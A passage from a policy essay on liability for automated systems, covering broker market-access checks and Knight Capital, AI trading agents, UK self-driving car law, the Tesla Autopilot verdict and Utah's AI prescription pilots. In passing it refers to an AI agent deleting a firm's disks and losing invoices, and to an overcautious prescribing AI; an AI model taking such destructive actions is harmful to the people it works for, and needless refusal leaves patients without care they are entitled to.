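Many firms argued that exchanges should do some of the checking, since an exchange could treat every order alike. The SEC allowed brokers to use exchanges' tools but kept brokers responsible for the checks. Brokers give customers access to the market and bear the immediate financial risk of the customers' orders. A broker can also add up a customer's orders across several exchanges, while each exchange sees only the orders sent to it.

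Competition was another reason for a uniform rule. Some brokers had declined to offer naked access because they thought it too dangerous, and the SEC feared that they would have to start offering it to keep their customers. Because every broker had the same duty, customers could not simply move to one that skipped the checks. This helps satisfy Kraakman's condition that wrongdoers cannot turn to another supplier.

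An order may pass through two or three brokers before it reaches an exchange, and each might leave the checks to the others, or all might repeat them. The SEC also dealt with this problem. Its rule puts the duty on the broker with market access, and the SEC said that the rule did not require several layers of checks on one order.

The SEC estimated that complying with the rule would cost the industry $114.4 million initially and $112.9 million a year after that, or a little over $80,000 per firm in each case. Some firms expected to pay more than $1 million a year each. The SEC answered that its figures were averages and that most brokers already had most of the controls. The law firm Cadwalader also thought the estimates were too low in *The SEC Publishes Final Rule Regulating Access to Securities Markets*. It warned that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, could use the rule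 as a "wedge" to demand more and more of brokers.

The Mercatus Center (2014), a market-oriented research group, criticised the SEC for failing to consider alternatives or explain how the rule would improve on the industry's own efforts. The SEC had in fact argued that brokers needed one standard across all markets. But it did not quantify the benefits, so its analysis cannot show that they exceeded the costs. It also conceded that the checks would slow trading and might drive out some small firms.

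### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The SEC's first case under the rule was against Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The facts come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on its order router, a system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software used the same switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when it had filled an order, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

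When the market opened on 1 August, the faulty server kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 automated emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". The emails concerned a separate batch of orders, for trading before the market's official opening at 9:30, but the same botched installation had caused them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building but could not tell where it came from. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers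 that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of that loss. It found that Knight had no adequate check at the last point before orders reached the market, such as comparing the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it.

In the settlement, the SEC calls brokers "gatekeepers to the financial markets", but the customers' orders that morning were ordinary, and the error came from Knight's own machine. The case is therefore little evidence of how well brokers stop other people's mistakes. It does show that a legal duty and a strong financial motive may not be enough to prevent such an error. The full rule had been in force for eight months, and Knight's own money was at risk. Its chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March without noticing that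 it said only that Knight had "processes" for complying. In much of its initial review, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router failed.

The case better supports the kind of check the rule requires. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would have stopped the router almost at once. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

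### Later enforcement and effects on trading

Other brokers had controls that were too loose to be effective. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the rule, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). Merrill would accept a single order for 5 million shares of one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Its mistaken orders disrupted the market at least 15 times from late 2012 to mid-2014, twice driving a company's share price down by 99% for a few seconds. Most of this happened after Knight's losses had made the danger clear. By 2016, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Latour Trading and Wedbush had also paid penalties of between $2.44 million and $7 million.

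Recent cases involve smaller sums and often concern employees who can overrule the computer. According to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*, TD Securities and a firm it absorbed had inadequate controls from 2021 until April 2026. For most of that time, they had no proper system for recording and reviewing when traders overrode a "soft block". The fine was $85,000. The same outlet's *FINRA fines GTS Securities for failing to prevent entry of erroneous orders* reports a $100,000 fine on a firm that had no written policy on when staff could disable its controls. Someone in a hurry can dismiss a soft block, just as they can dismiss a coding agent's permission prompt.

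These cases suggest that brokers may block too few orders, whereas critics of gatekeeper liability usually fear that gatekeepers will block too many. A broker earns money when customers trade and annoys them when it rejects an order. If it faces only a modest fine for poor controls, it may be tempted to set its limits so high that they rarely apply.

There is some evidence that the rule made trading cheaper. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studied the introduction of the credit and capital checks in November 2011. The checks slowed orders down and forced out some strategies that depended on speed. Firms that post standing offers to buy and sell shares then had more time to update their prices before faster traders could take advantage of old ones, and they passed all the savings on to the people who traded with them. The SEC had expected that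 the rule might instead make trading harder and more expensive. But the benefit came from slowing traders down, so it does not show how many mistakes the checks caught.

### AI agents with brokerage accounts

Ordinary investors can now let an AI agent trade for them. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* lists ten brokers and trading platforms that gave agents some form of access by June 2026, including Interactive Brokers, Robinhood and eToro. Some let the agent only view an account, some let it draft orders for the customer to approve, and some let it trade without approval.

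Robinhood customers can connect another company's agent to a separate account. As LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) explains, the agent can see all of a customer's accounts but trade only in the separate one, and the customer decides whether to approve each order. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer accepts "all risk for trades executed by AI agents".

Those terms do not remove the broker's duty under Rule 15c3-5 to check every order that goes to an exchange under its code. The rule makes no exception for orders that an AI model composed. Suppose an agent misreads a news story and puts a customer's entire $5,000 into a failing company. The order will pass the check because it is of normal size, at the market price and within the limit. The rule requires brokers to guard against runaway orders, but not to judge whether a trade is wise.

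Whether the broker owes the customer anything more is unsettled. In a letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress noted that brokers disclaim any role in supervising, monitoring or auditing the agents. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's other duties, such as acting in the customer's best interest, and what liability AI developers have. LexBlog adds that it is unclear who would count as the investment adviser. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) covers the Market Access Rule and has a new section on generative AI. The law firm Snell & Wilmer (2025) takes the report to mean that a broker's supervisory duties change materially once its AI systems can act. The SEC (2026) has proposed amending the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), but apparently only to fit the planned repeal of a separate rule that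 requires exchanges to try to prevent trades at prices worse than those quoted on other markets.

### How brokers do on the five tests

A broker sees each order before it reaches the exchange and can reject it automatically. It can do both partly because the SEC banned naked access, which let customers send orders to the exchange without passing through the broker's systems first. Legislators might likewise require a company to change its service if the company cannot see what agents do through it.

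Brokers can easily recognise crude errors. Wrongly rejecting an order usually delays the customer only briefly, although a fast trader may miss the opportunity altogether. Manipulation is much harder to detect. For example, US law on commodity trading defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. LexBlog points out that it is unclear how this definition applies to an AI agent, which may place and withdraw orders for reasons no person chose.

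Brokers are also difficult to bypass, because every order on an exchange must carry a member's code. They have good reason to check orders, since they may have to cover a customer's losses. Most can pay for an ordinary mistake, though Knight's losses left it struggling to meet its capital requirements. But brokers also have an interest in keeping limits loose, which regulators have to counter with inspections and fines.

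Having brokers check machines' orders depends largely on three features of the stock market, and most of what AI agents do lacks at least one of them.

Brokers need a licence, so the SEC already knew who they were and could inspect their records, demand a signature from the chief executive and, in the worst case, put a firm out of business. A company can offer file storage or email to AI agents without comparable permission, so a legislator who wanted similar checks there would first have to decide who should supervise these companies.

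Orders also reach stock exchanges through a limited number of firms, so about 1,375 firms could apply the checks to every order. But an agent can send an email or publish a post through many services, and if one refuses, it can try another. Deleting a disk is an exception, because the agent has to go through the company that holds it.

The hardest feature to reproduce elsewhere is that harmful orders show up as numbers. Share prices and trading volumes are public, so both a broker and its regulator can tell when a limit makes no sense. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports that one of TD's price controls allowed a 5% deviation, when the exchange's own guideline for clearly mistaken trades was 3%. An exchange can also often cancel clearly mistaken trades afterwards. Numerical limits should work for an agent that makes payments,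 but a cloud host has no public figure for what a disk is worth to the customer. The host could cap how many disks an agent may delete in an hour. That would stop a runaway program like Knight's, but it would not have saved the invoices, which were lost in a single deletion.

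## Driverless cars and the company that takes the driver's legal place

Traffic law has always relied on a driver whom the police can prosecute and an injured person can sue, but a driverless car may have nobody on board. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* therefore requires a company to accept responsibility for a car's driving before the car may legally drive itself. Anyone in the driving seat is then no longer responsible for the driving.

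### Who answers for the driving

The government may authorise a car only if it passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the car's own equipment must be able to control it without a person watching the road, ready to step in. The car must also drive to an acceptably safe standard, with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government applies the test to particular places and conditions, so a car could pass for motorways but fail for city streets.

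Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent. Its name goes on a public register, and the authorisation takes effect only when it appears there. Anyone the car injures can therefore look up the company.

Some cars will still have a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take control but is not driving. Others will carry only passengers, or nobody. Journeys without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems on the way. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives breakdowns as an example, and adds that the operator must keep the vehicle roadworthy. One company may be both the operator and the self-driving entity. UK Parliament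 also made it a crime to use a car on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised system is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

Authorised cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. A statement of safety principles will explain the standard in detail. According to the minister's announcement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles* (Lightwood, 2026), the draft covers control of the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users and adapting to road conditions.

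### The driver's immunity and the handover request

A user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the police can't prosecute the person in the seat. The immunity also covers the moments after that person takes over, provided the car caused the problem and the person drives as a careful driver would.

For other purposes, the user-in-charge still counts as the driver. The immunity does not cover a driver's condition or qualifications, so being drunk or unlicensed remains an offence. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, leaving the car where it has stopped illegally, or setting off in an obviously dangerous car. Someone who tampers with the equipment so that the car drives itself outside its authorised conditions also loses the immunity.

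The most delicate moment is the handover, when the car issues a "transition demand", the Act's term for a request that the person take control. The person must be able to notice the demand, even with a disability, and must have enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely during that time and give another alert when it runs out. After that, the person is responsible for the driving.

The car must also deal safely with a person who never responds, perhaps by pulling over. As an exception, the immunity continues if the car fails to do so and that failure causes the offence. This should make the person in the seat less of a moral crumple zone than a US pilot after a bad handover from the autopilot.

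However, a user-in-charge who relies on the immunity in court must prove that the car was driving itself and that the handover period had not ended. Only the car's records are likely to show this. The UK government said in a written statement that insurers will also need time-stamped data showing whether the system was active.

### Penalties for the company

Under the Act, a car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does anything that would be an offence with a person in control, assuming nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind. The regulator can therefore penalise the company when its car runs a red light, without having to decide whether the software knew or intended anything.

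It can order the company to prevent similar infractions, compensate road users or pay a fine, and the government may base the maximum fine on turnover. It can also restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation after an infraction. Because one authorisation can cover every car of a type, a suspension could stop thousands of cars from driving themselves, whereas disqualifying a bad human driver removes only that driver.

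Prison sentences are mainly for concealment. Withholding required safety information, or giving false information, carries up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Senior managers who consented can also be guilty, as can the person the company nominated to be responsible for the information. The SEC makes brokers' chief executives certify their controls for a similar reason. Separate inspectors will investigate crashes without assigning blame, as inspectors in Britain already do for air, rail and sea accidents.

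### Still a driver in the seat

As of late 2026, no British driver has this immunity. The government can't authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles, which Lightwood expects to put before them in 2027. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process by early September. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September under ordinary private-hire licences. A licensed driver sits ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the whole journey, even while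 the software drives, and so is still exposed to the kind of blame that the Act is meant to remove.

### The insurer pays first

Britain handles compensation separately from criminal immunity, under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for deaths, injuries and damage to other people's property. The insurer can then claim the money from anyone else legally liable for the accident, such as the manufacturer or another driver.

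The legal scholar Goudkamp, in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, explains why Parliament did not leave victims to sue the manufacturer. Victims might struggle to identify the right company within a corporate group, and that company might be overseas. Product liability claims in Britain are expensive and rarely succeed. An insurer's liability under the 2018 Act is strict, so the victim need not show that anyone programmed the car badly. The person in the driving seat can also claim for their own injuries, which a driver at fault in an ordinary car cannot do.

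Suppose that both Acts are fully in force and an authorised car is driving itself along a motorway while its owner reads. The car fails to recognise a stationary van and hits it, injuring the van's driver, whose damages come to £400,000. He claims from the car's insurer, which pays and then looks for evidence that the manufacturer is liable. The owner has committed no driving offence, but the regulator considers whether a human who drove as the car did would have committed one. If so, the regulator can fine the self-driving entity and suspend the authorisation until the company fixes the fault.

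Small changes to the facts alter the result:

| What happened | Who pays the van driver | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| The car hit the van without warning its owner | The insurer, without proof of fault | The self-driving entity |
| The owner slept through a handover request, and the car failed to stop safely | The insurer, probably without proof of fault | The self-driving entity |
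| The owner took over in good time and then drove carelessly | The same insurer, if the van driver proves the owner was careless | The owner |
| The owner had knowingly skipped a safety-critical software update | The insurer, which may recover the money from the owner under the policy | The self-driving entity, and the owner too if the danger was obvious |

Because one insurer covers both the car and its driver, it has less reason to argue about which of them was driving. Goudkamp points out that it still has some reason to, because if it can show that a human was driving, the victim has to prove fault, and a human driver who was hurt may get nothing.

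He also doubts that insurers will recover much from manufacturers. He suspects they will mostly pursue other motorists, since each of them has a British insurer. If so, British policyholders will bear much of the cost of a foreign company's mistakes. Higher premiums for an accident-prone model might still hurt its sales, but the regulator's fines would have to be the main deterrent.

Nobody has tested the scheme in practice. It applies only to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely, and in June 2026 the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) reported that the list was still empty.

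### American juries divide the blame afterwards

The United States has no national equivalent. Some states have passed laws making manufacturers liable for self-driving cars, but elsewhere a jury often decides who is liable after a crash. *Benavides v. Tesla* is an example in which both a human and a machine were involved.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had overstated what Autopilot could do and should have prevented drivers from using it on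 roads it was not designed for.

In August 2025, a Miami jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Claims Journal reports in *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside.

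Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026. Business groups filed a brief in July, summarised on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* page (2026), objecting to what they see as a new duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver. That argument seems weak to me as policy, because a driver's carelessness does not excuse a company that encouraged it, although Florida law may set a stricter test. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three states want the court to overturn the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. With compensation of $42.6 million, the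 limit would be about $128 million.

The case is still open more than seven years after the crash. An insurer that had to pay first would probably have compensated the victims much sooner, but the British Acts would not have helped here. Autopilot needs a human to watch the road, so it would fail the self-driving test, and McGee would have been an ordinary driver. Goudkamp criticises the 2018 Act for this limit, because it leaves out pedestrians injured by defective technology even when an attentive driver could not have prevented the crash. The jury assigned part of the blame to the company even though a human was formally in charge. Coding agents that ask for approval are in the same position as Autopilot, because a person is supposed to be watching them.

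California has moved a little closer to the British approach for traffic offences. In 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn, but California police had no way to ticket a car without a driver. Since July 2026, a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. The notice itself is not a fine.

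### How car companies do on the five tests

A self-driving entity is not a true gatekeeper, because the harmful action comes from the system it vouches for. That makes the first two tests easy to meet. The company's system detects what the car is about to do and can brake or pull over, so the company can intervene without waiting for a request it could refuse. The licensed operator, which watches other people's journeys and steps in, is closer to one of Kraakman's chaperones.

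It is hard to distinguish harmful driving from harmless driving, but society has had a century to write the rules of the road, and almost everyone agrees that collisions are bad. Driverless cars can also be too cautious. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) describes evidence that hesitant vehicles could add to congestion and danger. The committee was also unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's streets.

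Bypassing the company would be difficult and often criminal. Fines and the threat of suspension give it a strong reason to act, and the financial checks should ensure that it can pay. But if insurers rarely recover their money from manufacturers, lax regulators would leave a large gap in these incentives.

### Could one company answer for a general-purpose agent?

Naming a company in advance works for cars partly because other rules already apply to them. Type approval, which the Department for Transport describes in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), requires manufacturers to show that a vehicle meets technical standards before anyone can sell or register it. Registration links each number plate to a particular car. Insurance has been compulsory since 1930, so the 2018 Act could build on an existing industry. A single company can also usually test the finished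 car as a whole.

That last condition is already weaker than it looks. Wayve develops driving software for cars that other companies build, and Uber finds the passengers. The Act requires one company to answer for the combination. It also counts software and electronics outside the car as part of the car's equipment if they interact with it, so the company cannot disclaim responsibility for a faulty remote server.

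In the storage example, the agent platform would be the obvious company to make legally responsible, because it chose the model, designed the tools and could follow the session. But it did not choose the password the firm gave it, and it had never tested its agent on that firm's disks. The model developer might update the model next week, and the cloud host might change what its deletion command does. A car company, by contrast, controls its own updates and knows what motorways are like. If a platform had to vouch for every system a customer might connect, it would either refuse most connections or charge for risks it could not measure.

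There is also no agreed safety standard for general-purpose assistants, whereas the "careful and competent" driver is a familiar idea. The 2018 Act's compensation rules exclude purely financial losses, so they would not suit most office agents. A user can also run a freely downloadable model on her own computer, which leaves no platform to name as legally responsible. Parliament could make unsupervised driverless cars a crime because they can kill people, but a similar ban on unsupervised software would cover harmless hobby projects.

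The idea is more likely to work for narrow agents. Suppose a company sells a bookkeeping agent that uses a fixed model, connects only to approved accounting programs and can pay only existing suppliers. The company can test that combination, and a competent human bookkeeper provides a standard for judging it. A regulator could authorise the agent for those tasks alone, as the British Act authorises a car for certain roads. If a customer connected the agent to a cloud account and told it to delete disks, the customer would be using it outside its authorised conditions and would be responsible for the result.

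The handover rule would be easier to adopt, even for a general-purpose agent. A car at 60 miles an hour must do something while it waits for a person to respond, and stopping may be dangerous. An agent that is unsure what to do with a disk can usually leave it alone until someone replies.

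## AI prescriptions issued without a doctor

For generations, patients have received prescription medicine through a doctor, and US courts have built a liability rule around the doctor's role. The courts have also had to decide who must warn the patient when no doctor is involved.

### Why drug makers warn doctors instead of patients

Manufacturers normally have to warn users about a product's hidden dangers. For prescription drugs, most US courts let the manufacturer warn the prescribing doctor instead. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary doctrine, after a phrase in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals decision. The maker of a blood thinner can write that the drug is dangerous for people with bleeding ulcers, but only someone who has questioned the patient knows whether she has one. If the manufacturer warned the doctor properly and the doctor prescribed the drug carelessly,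 the patient's claim is against the doctor.

Two polio vaccine cases established the main exception. In *Davis v. Wyeth* (1968), a 39-year-old man became paralysed after taking an oral vaccine at a mass clinic in Montana. The risk from the vaccine was less than one in a million, but an adult his age was about as unlikely to catch polio without it, so he had a real choice to make, and no doctor had weighed it for him. The court held that Wyeth had to ensure that people taking the vaccine were warned, either by warning them itself or by requiring the buyer to do so.

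In *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), a nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave Wyeth's polio vaccine to an eight-month-old girl, who then developed polio. Wyeth had put a warning in the package, but nobody passed it on to the girl's parents. The court upheld a $200,000 award because Wyeth had reason to know that clinics would give out the vaccine without a doctor's judgement of each patient.

Massachusetts goes further and requires makers of birth control pills to warn women directly, because women largely make the choice themselves and may see a doctor only once a year. New Jersey does the same for drugs advertised to consumers, though few other states have followed. For childhood vaccines, however, Congress barred claims based only on a failure to warn the patient directly. It did so in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the business.

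### Is an AI prescriber like a mass vaccination clinic?

If an AI system prescribes a drug without a doctor reviewing the case, the patient seems to be in the same position as Davis. The manufacturer can't rely on a doctor's judgement, because no doctor made one. By analogy, the company that removed the doctor from the process should have to deal with the patient directly and be responsible for the result.

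The analogy is weaker than it looks, because an AI company does the doctor's job, not Wyeth's. The vaccine cases settle whom a drug maker must warn, but not what the party choosing the drug owes the patient, which is normally a question for malpractice law. Applied literally, the exception would put a new duty on an acne cream's maker, who may not know that an AI system is prescribing it.

The clinics also gave everyone the same vaccine, whereas an AI prescriber asks about allergies and other medicines. Its developer could argue that the software makes an individual judgement for each patient. Whether that is enough depends on what the doctrine is meant to protect. Good software might qualify if the doctrine protects only the quality of the decision, but not if it also depends on a licensed person who can be sued or lose her licence. The judges in 1968 and 1974 had no reason to separate the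 quality of the decision from the accountability of the person making it.

A warning wouldn't help much either. Davis could have weighed a one-in-a-million risk, but a patient who learns that the AI sometimes misreads photographs still can't tell whether it has misread hers. She can still decide whether to use the cream, though, while the software firm had no such choice once its agent had sent the deletion command.

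### Utah's renewal pilot

Utah is testing AI prescriptions issued without a doctor. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company that the state will not enforce particular rules against it for up to a year at a time. The professional licensing division must also sign. The first medical agreement went to Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews existing prescriptions. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, the service has operated since January 2026.

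The office published the contract as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), though the parties had signed it in October 2025. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national prescription database for a newer dose, then asks about side effects, recent illness, allergies and everything else she takes. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

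Under the original plan, a doctor would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every decision afterwards, and after that they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first step. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to the next step separately, once the system has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office agrees.

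That change makes sense, because 250 prescriptions are too few to reveal rare errors even within one group. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing none in 250. Spreading those 250 over nearly 200 drugs would have revealed even less about each drug.

The published results are limited. About three months after the launch, the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Where doctors disagreed with the AI, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. State slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, add that reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system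 tended to be overcautious. Neither document gives an agreement rate or the number of cases.

A doctor also approved every renewal in those early reports, so the reports describe how safe the AI is with a doctor checking it. The pilot is meant to measure its safety without that check.

Before the pilot, Doctronic relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, although its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from renewing a prescription for blood pressure pills.

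### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's AI goes further and chooses a treatment for patients who don't already have one. Since October 2026, adults in Utah have been able to send it photographs of their face, answer questions and receive a prescription for an acne cream or gel. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor reviews a sample of them every week.

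The state's own account, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, is stricter about the first stage, which requires approval by two independent doctors, and looser about the last, which requires monthly checks of at least 10% of cases. The AI can leave the first stage only if it agrees with the doctors in at least 95% of cases and has never missed a "hard stop", a condition that should have made it refuse.

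Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. That is above the threshold, but doctors may agree too readily if they see the AI's answer before forming their own. The figure would be more convincing if the doctors had chosen a treatment first and compared it with the AI's afterwards. Disagreement also doesn't always mean there was an error, since two dermatologists might reasonably choose different creams.

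Reviewing prescriptions after they are issued also protects fewer patients as the sample shrinks. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong, a 10% sample will contain one of the errors on average. That might be enough to expose a repeated fault, but the other nine prescriptions won't be corrected unless the patients complain. Even the patient whose error is found may have been using the medicine for weeks.

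### Who answers for a wrong prescription

Neither agreement protects the company from lawsuits by its patients. Under the Doctronic contract, anyone the AI harms can still sue, and the company must cover claims against the state arising from the company's work. The state gave up only its own power to punish the company for acts such as practising without a licence.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a critique in the journal JAMA Health Forum, objected that Doctronic's user terms disclaimed liability for the system, according to Stanford's summary (2026). The state's slides later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability". David Nau, a pharmacy professor, told Drug Topics (*Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions*, 2026) that Doctronic had acknowledged that it and its doctors were liable for any problems.

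The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms to disclaim or limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Nolla also had to submit the terms for review before it could begin. By contrast, a broker can still make its customers accept all the risk of an AI agent's trades, as Robinhood does.

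The Doctronic contract required adequate "financial resources" but did not mention an insurance policy. The office now tells the public that companies in the programme must either insure themselves or hold malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI. A company that insures itself pays claims out of its own money, and a start-up may have too little to compensate a badly injured patient. Requiring a minimum amount of outside insurance would be safer.

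Every prescription also carries the name of a licensed doctor, even when that doctor never saw the case. The office presents this as proof that an accountable professional is responsible for each order, and says the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic contract, under which the licensing division will not discipline a doctor whose only role was to be the named prescriber. The exemption seems fair to the doctor, who would otherwise be a clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone. But the patient can still sue only a named doctor who did not make the decision.

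Federal law may partly explain why the name is there. Pharmacists may supply prescription drugs only on the order of a licensed practitioner, and Utah can't waive federal rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether an AI tool can legally prescribe at all, and whether Nolla's product is a medical device that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration. The state says its agreements don't interfere with the agency's powers, which leaves both questions open.

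### A federal shield that assumes a professional

The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over their products' errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish how it designed and tested the model, tell professionals about the model's known limits and keep this information up to date. A developer that acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct would lose the protection.

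The bill extends the learned intermediary doctrine to software. The developer informs the professional, who judges the individual case and carries the malpractice risk. This is reasonable if the professional can judge the output. If she has only two minutes to check a confident recommendation, the bill would make her liable for most of the developer's mistakes.

The reasoning behind such a law doesn't apply when no professional takes part. A doctor approved the prescription for Nolla patient 50, so the company could at least argue for protection under the law. Patient 300's prescription went out before a doctor read it, and probably no doctor ever read patient 800's. In those two cases, nobody with medical training exercised the judgement that was supposed to justify the protection.

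A company might reply that a professional did "use" the tool, because a doctor set the protocol and allowed the prescription to be issued under her name. If a court accepted that, the developer would have immunity, and the patient would be left with a claim against a doctor who had made no decision about that patient's care. Congress could prevent this by limiting the immunity to cases in which a professional reviewed the particular decision before it took effect.

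Losing the shield would not make the developer automatically liable, because the patient would still have to prove her claim under ordinary state law. The bill's reasoning therefore supports letting patients sue developers, but not holding developers strictly liable.

### Limits in place of a veto

Utah has replaced the doctor's discretion to refuse a prescription with fixed limits. Nolla's AI may choose only from mild treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. A computer can apply these limits, just as it can apply a broker's limits on price and order size, and they work mainly by keeping the possible harm small.

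Doctronic's list is much longer and includes blood thinners, for which a mistake could be fatal. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm medicine that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate. It's reassuring that the state can shorten the list, but both drugs were on it when the parties signed.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any time, and both systems must also pass difficult cases to one. That handover depends on the AI recognising that a case is difficult. If a patient forgets to mention a new medicine, the software may detect nothing unusual, while a doctor who has known her for years might ask about it.

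The state can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. In the acne pilot, the company must report a severe reaction or a critical failure within 24 hours, and the AI can then no longer prescribe without a doctor's approval.

### What the pharmacist can still refuse

In the Utah pilots, a pharmacist still fills the AI's prescriptions and can decline any that look invalid or dangerous, as US pharmacists can with any prescription. Doctronic must label its renewals as coming from an AI, and a pharmacist with doubts can send the case to one of the company's doctors. Every company in the programme that issues prescriptions must also give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional.

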